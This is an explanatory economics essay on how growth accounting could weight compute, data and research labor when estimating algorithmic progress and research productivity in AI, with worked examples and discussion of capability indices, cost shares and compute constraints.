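# Weighting compute, data and research labor in accounts of AI progress

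## How growth accounting weights inputs, and what is missing for AI

Growth accounting is a method economists use to divide the growth in output of a country, industry or firm among the inputs that produced it, usually labor and capital (machines, buildings, software). The inputs nearly always leave some growth unexplained, which economists attribute, with varying confidence, to technical progress. AI models have improved quickly while their developers used more computing power (compute), training data and research staff. Researchers who study artificial intelligence have borrowed growth accounting to try to estimate how much of the improvement came from each of these inputs and how much came from better algorithms.

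Growth accounting gives each input a weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Economists also call this the output elasticity of the input. For an ordinary industry, statisticians calculate the weights from records of how much was paid for each input. No such records exist for the AI output that matters most, so its weights have to come from another source.

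### Solow's equation

The standard form of the method goes back to Robert Solow's 1957 article "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". Solow wrote output Y as

Y = A × F(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labor, F is a function that turns the two into output, and A is the level of technology. Write g(Y) for the growth rate of Y, and likewise for the rest. Differentiating the function with respect to time and dividing by Y gives

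g(Y) = a × g(K) + b × g(L) + g(A)

where a and b are the input weights of capital and labor. Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labor. Nobody observes A, so its growth is whatever makes the equation balance: output growth minus the weighted sum of input growth. That is the residual, also known as total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

If an economy's output grows by 3% in a year while capital grows by 4% and labor by 1%, then with weights of 0.35 on capital and 0.65 on labor, capital contributes 1.4 points and labor 0.65. The remaining 0.95 points are the residual, which is the measure of technical progress. With weights of one half each, capital contributes 2 points and labor 0.5, and the residual falls by almost half, to 0.5. The drop equals the change in the weight (0.15) times the gap between the two growth rates (3 points), so the error from a wrong weight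 grows with that gap and is zero when the inputs grow at the same rate.

Solow defined technical change broadly, as "any kind of shift in the production function". *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of the economics of innovation, quotes this definition alongside the economist Moses Abramovitz's name for the residual, "a measure of our ignorance". The residual includes the effects of better management and any error in measuring the inputs or the output.

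### Why a payment can stand in for an elasticity

An elasticity describes a technology, and one cannot simply look it up. Economists get at it through the behavior of firms. Suppose a firm sells its product at a price P and hires labor at a wage W, and is too small to influence either. One more hour of labor adds a little output, the marginal product of labor, written ∂Y/∂L, which the firm can sell for P × ∂Y/∂L. While that sum exceeds the wage, hiring another hour adds to profit. When it falls short, cutting an hour does. A firm that maximizes profit therefore settles where

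P × ∂Y/∂L = W

Multiply both sides by L and divide both by P × Y:

(∂Y/∂L) × (L/Y) = (W × L) / (P × Y)

The left side is the elasticity of output with respect to labor, the weight b. The right side is labor's factor share, the wage bill divided by the value of output. A firm that sells 1,000 units at $1 and pays ten workers $65 each has a labor share of 65%. If it has hired the number of workers that maximizes profit, one more worker adds about 65 units, so 10% more labor yields about 6.5% more output, and the elasticity is 0.65. The same argument works for capital, with a rental price in place of the wage.

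So far the argument has needed only a firm that takes prices as they come and maximizes profit. Constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, add a separate result. Under constant returns, multiplying both inputs by any number m multiplies output by m. Differentiate that statement with respect to m, set m to 1, and the result is

K × ∂Y/∂K + L × ∂Y/∂L = Y

which is Euler's theorem for this kind of function. If each input earns its marginal product, the payments use up the value of output exactly. The weights sum to 1, and a statistician who knows labor's share knows capital's as well.

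Income shares can misstate the true weights when returns to scale aren't constant or firms have market power. If the true weights summed to 1.2, paying every input its marginal product would cost 120% of revenue. If they summed to 0.8, a fifth of revenue would remain as profit, and a statistician who assigned capital all the revenue not paid to labor would set capital's weight 0.2 too high. With market power, a firm that charges 25% more than its marginal cost will have a labor share of 0.52 when the elasticity of output with respect to labor is 0.65, because the markup raises revenue, which is the share's denominator.

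The weights also change over time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper that applies growth accounting to US automation, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the factor shares for a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). That elasticity measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes the tasks in production complements. Capital's share then falls when capital, adjusted for its productivity, grows faster than output. A share calculated from this year's payments therefore applies only to roughly this year's mix of inputs. The weights stay constant only if the elasticity is exactly 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas function.

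### The method in official use

US statistical agencies run this calculation every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, in the concepts chapter of its methods handbook, defines each weight as the payment to the input divided by the value of output. It assumes perfectly competitive markets for output and inputs, and constant returns to scale. It also places technology outside the function F, so technical progress favors neither input (economists call this Hicks-neutral). Because the data are annual, the agency measures the shares again each year and weights the growth between two adjacent years by the average of their shares.

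Even here, capital services have no market price when a firm owns its machines, because it pays nobody rent for them, so the agency has to construct one. In its simplest form, the rental price of an asset is its purchase price times the sum of the depreciation rate and a rate of return. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chooses the rate of return that makes the calculated rents add up to the industry's capital costs. For detailed manufacturing industries, it calculates those costs as the value of output minus labor compensation and purchased inputs. The Bureau can infer the missing price because it knows the value of output, and the input costs have to add up to that value.

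The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) reports that US output grew by 2.33% a year over the period. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points, labor 0.58 and TFP 0.65. Each input's contribution is its growth rate times its share of nominal payments, as in the worked example.

Two details in the account matter for applying the method to AI. Economists once believed, partly because of Solow's own work, that technical change explained most US growth, but later accounts attributed the largest share to the accumulation of inputs, above all capital. In real estate, the agency warns, measured TFP growth may partly reflect a price mismatch, because the account values owner-occupied housing at equivalent rents as an output and at the calculated cost of capital as an input. The residual of 0.65 is fairly solid by the standards of growth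 accounting, but it still depends on choices like these.

### The missing price

Compute and researchers both have prices, since developers buy chips or rent them by the hour and pay researchers salaries. But nobody can buy a unit of capability. Customers pay for access to a model, by the month or by the amount of text it processes, and the bill doesn't show how much of the charge is for the model being more capable than last year's.

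Growth accounting needs two quantities that are missing for AI. The first is the growth of real output, which statisticians normally get by dividing the value of sales by a price index. The second is the dollar value of output, P × Y, which is the denominator of every factor share. A capability index, which gives a single score for how capable AI models are, can substitute imperfectly for the first. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI. But a capability score has no dollar value, so it can't supply the denominator.

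Revenue is a poor denominator for calculating factor shares in AI, though it is the obvious candidate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of the feedback loops through which AI might speed up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe that the revenues of AI firms are likely to be only a small share of the value those firms create. They cite experiments that ask people how much money they would want for giving up chatbots, from which the experimenters estimate that the benefit to consumers substantially exceeds what the firms earn. Investors also cover much of what labs spend, so spending can exceed revenue. If a lab had $10 billion in sales this year and spent $15 billion on inputs (invented figures), its factor shares would sum to 1.5, whereas the weights in a function with constant returns must sum to 1. The mismatch arises because the lab is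 buying inputs now in the hope of sales later.

National accounts don't help either. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, that the accounts include AI in categories such as software, computing equipment and data, not as a separate input. No official price index captures how fast AI has become cheaper. They propose a quality-adjusted price, which divides the observed price of AI services by an index of capability, and have built one as a proof of concept. This is sensible, but the price can't provide an independent measure of capability because calculating it already requires one.

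Data poses a different problem because developers never pay for much of what they train on, and an input that costs nothing has a factor share of zero however useful it is. For inputs that do cost money, dividing the spending on each by total spending on inputs avoids the need for an output price. This ratio, called the cost share, can replace the factor share if the lab minimizes its costs and returns to scale are constant.

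### Two levels, two residuals

AI progress also differs from the textbook case because it has two production processes, one feeding the other. In one, a developer turns training compute, data and algorithms into a capable model. In the other, a research staff with its own compute turns effort into better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues model the two processes separately, and each needs its own set of weights.

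| | Making models capable | Improving algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Capability | Gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Inputs | Training compute, data, algorithmic efficiency | Researchers, experimental compute, internal inference compute |
| Residual | Algorithmic-progress residual | Research-productivity residual |

Training compute is the computation used to produce the released model. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

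Research effort consists of researchers, experimental compute and internal inference compute. Experimental compute is used for runs whose results never go into a released model, such as trials of a new architecture. Internal inference compute is what a lab uses to run its own models as research assistants, for example to write code.

Analysts seldom observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure the growth of capability, subtract the weighted growth of training compute and data, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues liken this procedure to Solow's. The remainder is known as the algorithmic-progress residual. If doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability exactly as much as doubling training compute, the two have the same weight, and analysts can convert the residual into growth in algorithmic efficiency by dividing it by the weight on compute.

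The compute weight has an unusually large effect on the estimated growth of algorithmic efficiency, because lowering it both increases the residual and reduces the number the residual is divided by. Suppose an index of capability grows by 12% in a year, training compute and data each grow by 10%, and the weights are 0.6 on compute and 0.3 on data. (Real growth rates in AI are far higher, and analysts use logarithms to handle them.) The inputs contribute 6 and 3 points, which leaves a residual of 3, so algorithmic efficiency has grown by 3 / 0.6, or 5%. If the compute weight is 0.5 instead, the residual is 4 and the estimate is 4 / 0.5, or 8%.

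A common shortcut avoids choosing weights by writing capability as algorithmic efficiency times training compute. This gives compute a weight of 1 and ignores data. It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues say this is false, citing work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues which found that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large training runs. In an extreme case they describe, algorithms are so advanced that developers lack the compute to exploit them, and capability rises with the square of compute. An analyst who divides capability by compute then gets a number that grows as fast as compute, and reports it as algorithmic progress even though the algorithms have not changed.

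The growth of algorithmic efficiency is then treated as the output of research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as a weighted average of the growth of its three inputs, with weights that sum to 1. A separate number, the return to research, is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that goes with 1% growth in effort. Any remaining growth in algorithmic efficiency is the research-productivity residual. An error in the compute weight carries over to this step because it changes the growth in algorithmic efficiency that has to be explained.

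Nobody outside the labs knows the weights within research effort, but Cunningham and colleagues don't need them for their rough calculation. They estimate that research staff and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year, so any weighted average of the two is also about threefold. This no longer holds once internal inference compute is included, because it has grown much faster. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave internal inference out because it probably still makes up a low share of spending and their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. Leaving it out looks hard to defend for 2026, and its weight will matter a good deal.

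### Counting researchers twice

Researchers contribute to capability by improving algorithms, which the equation for capability already includes. Adding researchers as a separate input, next to compute and data, would count that contribution twice.

In the example where algorithmic efficiency grew by 5%, suppose that the number of researchers grew by 4% and that experimental compute and internal inference compute each grew by 5%. If their weights in research effort are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the return to research is 1, research effort grew by 4.5%, which leaves a research-productivity residual of 0.5%. If an analyst also enters researchers in the capability equation with a weight of 0.2, their growth accounts for 0.8 of the 12 points there. The algorithmic-progress residual shrinks from 3 to 2.2 points, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 5% to about 3.7%. The analyst then subtracts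 the same 4.5% growth in research effort and finds that research productivity fell by about 0.8%.

In points of capability growth (the research rows are the figures above times 0.6, the weight on algorithmic efficiency), the two accounts compare as follows:

| Source of growth | Researchers counted once | Researchers counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Data | 3.0 | 3.0 |
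| Researchers, entered directly | – | 0.8 |
| Researchers, through algorithms | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experimental compute | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Internal inference compute | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Research-productivity residual | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Both columns add up, so checking the totals doesn't reveal the error. The right-hand column gives researchers an extra 0.8 points taken from the residual, which turns a small gain in research productivity into a decline. Anyone who concludes from that column that "ideas are getting harder to find" is misreading a bookkeeping error.

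Economists met the same problem in ordinary firms, whose payrolls and equipment already include the people and laboratories that do research and development (R&D). If an accountant first subtracts the contributions of all labor and capital, then looks for the contribution of R&D in what remains, the subtraction has already removed a normal return on the research. *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to r&d* supports the usual reading of such results within growth accounting, which is that the measured contribution is only the return above what the inputs would normally earn.

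An analyst can validly include researchers in the capability equation by removing algorithmic efficiency from it. Capability then depends on training compute, data and the three research inputs. Researchers have a weight of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the account reproduces the left-hand column. However, the algorithmic-progress residual no longer appears as a separate figure.

In practice, staff and chips are hard to assign to a single input. An engineer who spends the year filtering training data is improving the data, or the algorithms if one counts filtering as a method, and her salary may appear under either heading or both. A lab can likewise use the same cluster for experiments in March and for the final training run in June. An account has to divide people and machines by how they were used, but lab budgets mostly list their cost.

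## What can be weighted when capability has no natural unit

If steel output grows by 12% a year, the growth rate is the same in tons or kilograms. A capability index is harder to handle because its zero and its unit are both arbitrary.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark (a standard set of test questions) a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

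σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding 100 to every C and D, or doubling every C and D while halving every α, leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues choose a scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index so that these models score 130 and 150.

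From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the score therefore rises 15% on the published scale and 46% on the original one. Dividing either percentage by the growth of compute would give an elasticity that depends on where Epoch AI put its zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by defining capability as the exponential of the ECI. Each additional point then multiplies capability by the same factor, and the logarithm of capability rises by the number of points gained. Adding a constant to every score no longer affects measured growth, but changing the size of a point still would.

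### Stating the residual in training compute

Write the change in the index over a year as

ΔI = w × Δln T + r

where T is training compute, w is the weight on compute and r is the residual. The weight is in index points per log unit, and one log unit is a 2.72-fold increase in compute. The equation leaves out data, so for now r includes whatever data contributed.

Suppose the index rises by 15 points in a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues take a weight of 6.5 from a regression of ECI on compute, and cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. With 4.5-fold growth, ln T rises by 1.504. Compute then explains 6.5 × 1.504, or about 9.8 points, and the residual is about 5.2 points.

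A residual of 5.2 points is hard to interpret. Dividing it by the compute weight, as in the earlier example, gives 0.80 log units, and e to the power 0.80 is about 2.2. Better methods, together with any growth in data, raised the index by as much as 2.2 times the training compute would have done. This is the residual in compute-equivalent units. If Epoch AI doubled the scale tomorrow, the calculation would change as follows:

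| | ECI scale | Scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index, points | 15 | 30 |
| Weight on compute, points per log unit | 6.5 | 13 |
| Explained by compute, points | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Residual, points | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Residual, as a multiple of training compute | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Every figure in points doubles. The compute-equivalent residual comes from dividing points by points, so the factor of two cancels.

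Rescaling also leaves the ratios between weights unchanged, for the same reason. Suppose data has a weight of 3.25 points per log unit (an invented figure), so that 1% more data has the same effect as 0.5% more compute. On the doubled scale the weights are 6.5 and 13, and the equivalence still holds. If the quantity of data doubled over the year, it would explain about 2.3 of the 5.2 points, and the compute-equivalent residual would drop from 2.2 to about 1.6 on either scale. An analyst can hope to discover the relative weights of compute and data, but there is no fact about their absolute size, which depends on the chosen scale.

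Ho and colleagues run this calculation on real models, using their original scale. Their compute weight is 0.168 per log unit, averaged over three families of Meta's models, and they estimate that the index would have risen by 0.297 a year with compute held constant. Together, these figures imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. On the published scale, where 0.84 of their units make 20 points, the weight is about 4.0 points and the yearly rise about 7.1, which again gives about a sixfold fall in the compute needed.

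Converting the weights of 0.168 and 6.5 to a common scale makes them comparable, at 4.0 and 6.5, and also reveals a disagreement. Ho and colleagues credit a given increase in compute with much less capability than Cunningham and colleagues do. Their own estimates of the yearly gain range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, largely because the compute weight is uncertain, and changing the units will not narrow that range.

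Anyone who rescales the index must do so in every equation that includes capability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strongly research effort must respond to capability before AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs. With a return to research of 1 and a compute weight of 6.5, the threshold is about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Doubling the scale would make each point half as large and lower the threshold to 7.7% per point, leaving the conclusion unchanged. Doubling the compute weight but keeping the response at 15% per point would double the apparent strength of the feedback loop.

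### Bending the scale

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, objects that the S-shaped curve is an assumption and that other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well. The curve determines how many points separate two models, so a different one would lengthen some parts of the scale and shorten others, which is a more serious problem than stretching the whole index. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

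A compute-equivalent gain can be defined even when capability has no natural unit. Suppose this year's methods reach the same level of capability as last year's with half the compute. The gain is twofold, whatever score is assigned to that level. But analysts seldom have such a matched pair at the frontier, so they use a weight to estimate the gain. A constant weight works only if each log unit of compute adds the same number of points to the score.

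This can go badly wrong with another measure of capability, the time horizon devised by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the 15 points in the example are three doublings, say from one hour to eight. If the analyst counts in doublings, the compute weight is 1.3 per log unit and the residual is still 2.2-fold.

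When the horizon is measured in hours, the weight on compute grows with the horizon. At one hour, 1% more compute adds about 0.009 hours, a weight of 0.9 hours per log unit. At eight hours, it adds about 0.072 hours, a weight of 7.2. For the same models and compute, using the weight from the start of the year attributes 1.4 of the 7 hours gained to compute and gives a compute-equivalent residual above 500-fold. Using the weight from the end of the year attributes almost 11 hours to compute, more than the whole gain, and gives a residual of about 0.6, as if the algorithms had got worse.

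The ECI is safer to use because it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute in the data Ho and colleagues collected. That is enough to justify a constant weight, even if equal gaps in ECI are not equal gains in some deeper sense of capability. The essay is most persuasive against the claim that they are.

The essay's complaint about benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Designers pick tests that separate current models, and a different mix of tests can change which model scores higher. Ho and colleagues find that Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. An index with more coding would therefore change the estimate of how much compute it takes to match a Claude model. Dividing by the compute weight won't remove this problem, because it has nothing to do with units.

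### Weights that sum to one

For a steelworks, constant returns to scale is an empirical claim, because the owner could find out whether doubling the furnaces and workers doubles the steel.

Rescaling a capability index can make any set of positive weights sum to 1. The weights of 6.5 and 3.25 from the example sum to 9.75, so dividing the index by 9.75 turns them into two thirds and one third, while the compute-equivalent residual stays at 1.6. A sum of 1 is therefore a convention about units, and no observation could contradict it. Unlike constant returns in a steelworks, it implies nothing about payments to inputs, because a capability score has no dollar value.

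Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument about research. They give research effort constant returns to scale and say that this loses no generality, because effort is a latent index, which nobody observes directly. Algorithmic efficiency does have a fixed unit, since it is a multiple of training compute. If doubling every research input less than doubles algorithmic efficiency, a lower return to research accounts for the shortfall.

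Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more researchers eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 0.3%, 1% more experimental compute by 0.2% and 1% more internal inference compute by 0.1%. These sum to 0.6, which an analyst can treat as the return to research. Dividing each by that sum gives effort weights of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Doubling the weights and halving the return to 0.3 describes the same facts. If every input triples, effort triples under weights that sum to 1 and grows ninefold under weights that sum to 2, but algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.9-fold either way. Weights that sum to 1 are the practical choice because cost shares also sum to 1.

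The argument works only if the relative weights of the inputs don't depend on the overall scale of research, though they may depend on the inputs' proportions. If a lab with ten times as much of every input found experimental compute more important relative to staff, no adjustment to the return to research could account for it. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, so this could well matter. They also acknowledge that using a single index of effort assumes that all research inputs interact with existing algorithms in the same way.

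Economists who study how children acquire skills face the same problem, because they observe test scores and not the skill itself. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2021) finds that fixing the zero and the unit of skill can be harmless with one production function but a strong assumption with another. With the trans-log function, whose input weights vary with the amounts used, the choice affects the estimated parameters and some of the predictions. The paper's remedy is to calculate quantities that do not depend on the choice, just as the compute-equivalent residual does not change when the capability index is stretched.

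### Giving output a money value

A dollar value for AI output would provide a unit of measurement and the missing denominator for factor shares. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) attempt to estimate this value for the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They use data centers' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips run, then multiply those hours by rental prices. This gives compute spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. For lack of better data, they assume that half of the compute goes to inference (running finished models) and half to training and research.

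To convert spending on inference into a quantity, Korinek and McKelvey need a price for constant quality. They use API prices, the fees developers pay per million tokens (fragments of words) to use a model through a software interface. Their data, from the marketplace OpenRouter, give the lowest price in each tier of benchmark performance. They link the monthly price changes within tiers into one index, which falls by 97% a year, or 35-fold. Models' answers to benchmark questions have also been getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price falls by only about 94%, or 16-fold. Spending on inference grows about 2.4-fold a year, and multiplying this by 16 gives growth in inference output of about 39-fold.

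| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 145% | 142% |
| Physical compute | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference output | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training output | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which adds the markup on AI services and subtracts the electricity and labor that the AI sector buys from the rest of the economy. It reached about $250 billion in 2025 and grew by roughly 2,600% in real terms in each of the two years, compared with about 145% in dollars. Nearly all of that difference comes from the price adjustment, which assumes that inference providers' profit margins stayed about the same. If providers cut prices by accepting lower margins, the adjustment would count that as technical progress. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge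 that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain.

Even if all these numbers were right, they would give prices for AI services, not for frontier capability. If no lab released a better model for a year but the price of existing performance fell 16-fold, measured inference output would rise sharply while frontier capability stayed the same. Doubling the number of chips that serve an existing model would likewise double inference output without adding to capability.

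When a model reaches a new performance tier, Korinek and McKelvey add the tier to their price index only the following month, because it has no earlier price for comparison. The index then tracks how fast the new capability gets cheaper but leaves out the gain from its arrival. Price statisticians have long struggled with new goods. Korinek and McKelvey cite Hausman's estimate that the official US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones.

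Training output is closer to what an account of capability needs, but labs don't sell it by the unit. Korinek and McKelvey adjust it using a 2024 estimate, by Anson Ho and other researchers, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Because that estimate already measures algorithmic progress, it would be circular to use the adjusted output to find the weights on compute and data, and then use those weights to estimate algorithmic progress.

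Factor shares calculated from AI services revenue would measure what chips, electricity and engineers contribute to serving a finished model. Korinek and McKelvey provisionally put the labor cost at 10% of inference compute spending. The weights for making the next model more capable could be quite different.

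## Deriving weights from what labs spend

Factor shares are unavailable, so Cunningham and colleagues use cost shares to weight the inputs within research effort. They justify this with an argument about how a sensible lab would divide its budget.

### From a budget to a set of weights

Suppose a lab wants to reach some level of research effort R as cheaply as it can. It buys a quantity X of each input at a price p. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of effort. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one input to another and get more research for the same money. For every input i, then,

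p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort and is the same for all inputs. Multiply both sides by X_i to get the spending on input i, then divide by total spending. The unknown μ cancels, and the cost share S_i is

S_i = p_i X_i / Σ p_j X_j = (∂R/∂X_i) X_i / Σ (∂R/∂X_j) X_j

Under constant returns to scale, the last denominator equals R by Euler's theorem. The expression then becomes (∂R/∂X_i) × (X_i/R), which is the elasticity of research effort with respect to input i, so the weight equals the cost share. Without constant returns, cost shares would still be proportional to the weights.

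Leaving aside internal inference compute for now, suppose a lab spends $6 billion a year on experimental compute and $4 billion on researchers. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, 1% more compute costs $60 million and adds 0.6% to effort, while 1% more staff costs $40 million and adds 0.4%. An extra 1% of effort costs $100 million either way, so the lab has no reason to shift money between the two. If compute's true weight were 0.7, the lab could get more effort from the same budget by buying more compute and hiring fewer people.

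Cost shares then serve as the weights in the growth of research effort:

g(R) = S_L × g(L) + S_E × g(E) + S_K × g(K)

where L is researchers, E is experimental compute and K is internal inference compute. Suppose the invented lab's compute grows fourfold in a year and its staff doubles. In logarithms, effort grows by 0.6 × ln 4 + 0.4 × ln 2, or 1.11, which is 3.03-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year and the return to research is 1, research productivity changes by a factor of 3 / 3.03, a fall of 1%.

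### Getting the same growth from prices

An outsider may know what a lab spends without knowing how many chips or people the money bought. Cunningham and colleagues give a second formula for this case, known as the dual of the first. Spending is price times quantity, so its growth splits in two:

g(spending) = Σ S_i × g(p_i) + Σ S_i × g(X_i)

The last sum is the growth of research effort. Effort therefore grows at the rate of spending minus the rate of input-price inflation.

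In this example, the price of compute halves over the year, researchers' pay stays flat, and the invented lab doubles its spending on each input, to $12 billion for compute and $8 billion for research labor. The weighted price index falls by 34%, and dividing the doubling in spending by 0.66 gives 3.03 again. The two formulas must agree because one is a rearrangement of the other, so their agreement is not evidence that the weights are right. The price index also depends on the weights.

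Nor can the analyst borrow an existing price index. Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not, so no off-the-shelf index fits AI research. For the invented lab, the choice of index matters enormously:

| Price index | Price change | Growth of research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General inflation of 2% | +2% | 1.96-fold | +53% |
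| Researchers' pay only | 0% | 2-fold | +50% |
| Compute only | −50% | 4-fold | −25% |
| Compute and pay, weighted 60/40 | −34% | 3.03-fold | −1% |

One proposal is for labs to publish their annual research spending together with their own price index. This would help a lot, though outsiders would have to trust the labs' weights.

### Why cost and not revenue

The case for cost shares comes from earlier work on productivity. Hall (1989), in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, considered firms with market power, whose markups make labor's share of revenue too low to use as its weight. Dividing by total cost instead of revenue removes profit from the denominator. This works whatever the firm charges for its product, as long as it takes the prices of its inputs as given. However, it requires an estimate of the cost of capital, which Solow could avoid by assigning capital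 all the revenue that labor didn't earn.

Losses distort revenue shares in the opposite direction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Financial Express' summary of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Its operating costs were therefore about 2.8 times its revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports an operating profit of nearly $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June 2026. An input that made up half of costs in both periods would have had a revenue share of 1.38 in the first and 0.46 in the second, even if the technology had not changed.

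Switching between cost shares and revenue shares matters less in established industries. *Market Power, Economic Profitability, and Productivity Growth Measurement*, a study of US manufacturing, finds that the two are roughly equal. It also finds that economies of scale and inputs that firms cannot adjust quickly cause substantial errors in measured productivity.

Hall reached a similar conclusion with a different test. If the residual measures technology, it should not change when, for example, military spending raises demand for an industry's output. It did change in a great many industries, even when he calculated it with cost shares. He concluded that the main cause was increasing returns together with market power. For research effort, the return to research can account for economies of scale, at least if scale doesn't change the relative weights. Inputs that a lab cannot adjust freely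 are a bigger concern.

### When compute runs out

The derivation assumes a lab can buy as much of every input as it wants at the going price. But Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

A lab in this position stops buying compute because there is no more to buy. Another hour on a chip would still be worth more to it than the price. What one more unit is worth to its user is the shadow price, and it should replace the market price in the derivation. If compute is worth k times its price, its corrected weight is

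k × S_E / (k × S_E + S_L)

With k = 1.5, the invented lab's 60/40 split gives compute a weight of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%, and labor a weight of 31%. The recorded shares therefore give compute too little weight and labor too much. If compute is growing faster than staff, using those shares also understates the growth of research effort and makes the research-productivity residual too large.

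The premium of 50% is only an example. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource, so research uses chips that could have served customers. In the first half of 2026, the company earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it could have sold more at the same prices, k might be well above 1.5, and k = 5 would put compute's weight at 88%. That is probably too high, because resellers and marketing take part of each sale, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between research and customers. Still, there is little reason to think k is close to 1.

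But the weights depend only on the premium on compute relative to the premium on labor. If an additional researcher would also be worth 50% more than the lab pays, the two corrections cancel and the weights return to 60/40.

### Capacity booked ahead

Labs also commit to compute long before they use it. Anthropic attributes part of its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the company's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion in planned spending over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or would owe regardless of how much compute it used. This year's compute bill therefore reflects what the lab expected when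 it made those commitments.

Hall allows for such delays. In his model, a firm chooses its capital in advance, so the value of that capital in use differs from its rental price by a forecasting error. The resulting error in the weight is roughly the forecasting error multiplied by both cost shares. For a lab with cost shares of 60% and 40%, compute that turns out to be worth 10% more than its price shifts the weights by a little over two percentage points, so modest forecasting errors have little effect on the weights.

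If a lab underestimates how much compute it will need, compute becomes scarce and its spending share gives it too low a weight, as with rationing. If the lab books too much, it pays for chips that add little, and compute's weight is too high. When compute is growing faster than staff, that excess weight leads the analyst to overstate the growth of effort and understate the residual.

If labs forecast correctly on average, these errors would cancel over many years. Anthropic's use of "consistently" suggests that its errors for compute have so far been mostly in the same direction. Evidence from other industries doesn't firmly show that such errors cancel, either. In a separate test, Hall compared the expected return on capital with its expected rental price and found strong mismatches in quite a few US industries. He concluded that either those industries had increasing returns or their firms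 systematically invested too much.

### What a researcher costs

A researcher's wage is only part of the cost of hiring her. The lab also has to find and interview candidates, and experienced colleagues have to take time from their own work to train new hires. A lab that is doubling its staff may also run short of people who can manage them. It will then stop hiring even though another researcher would still add more to progress than her wage would if spent on compute.

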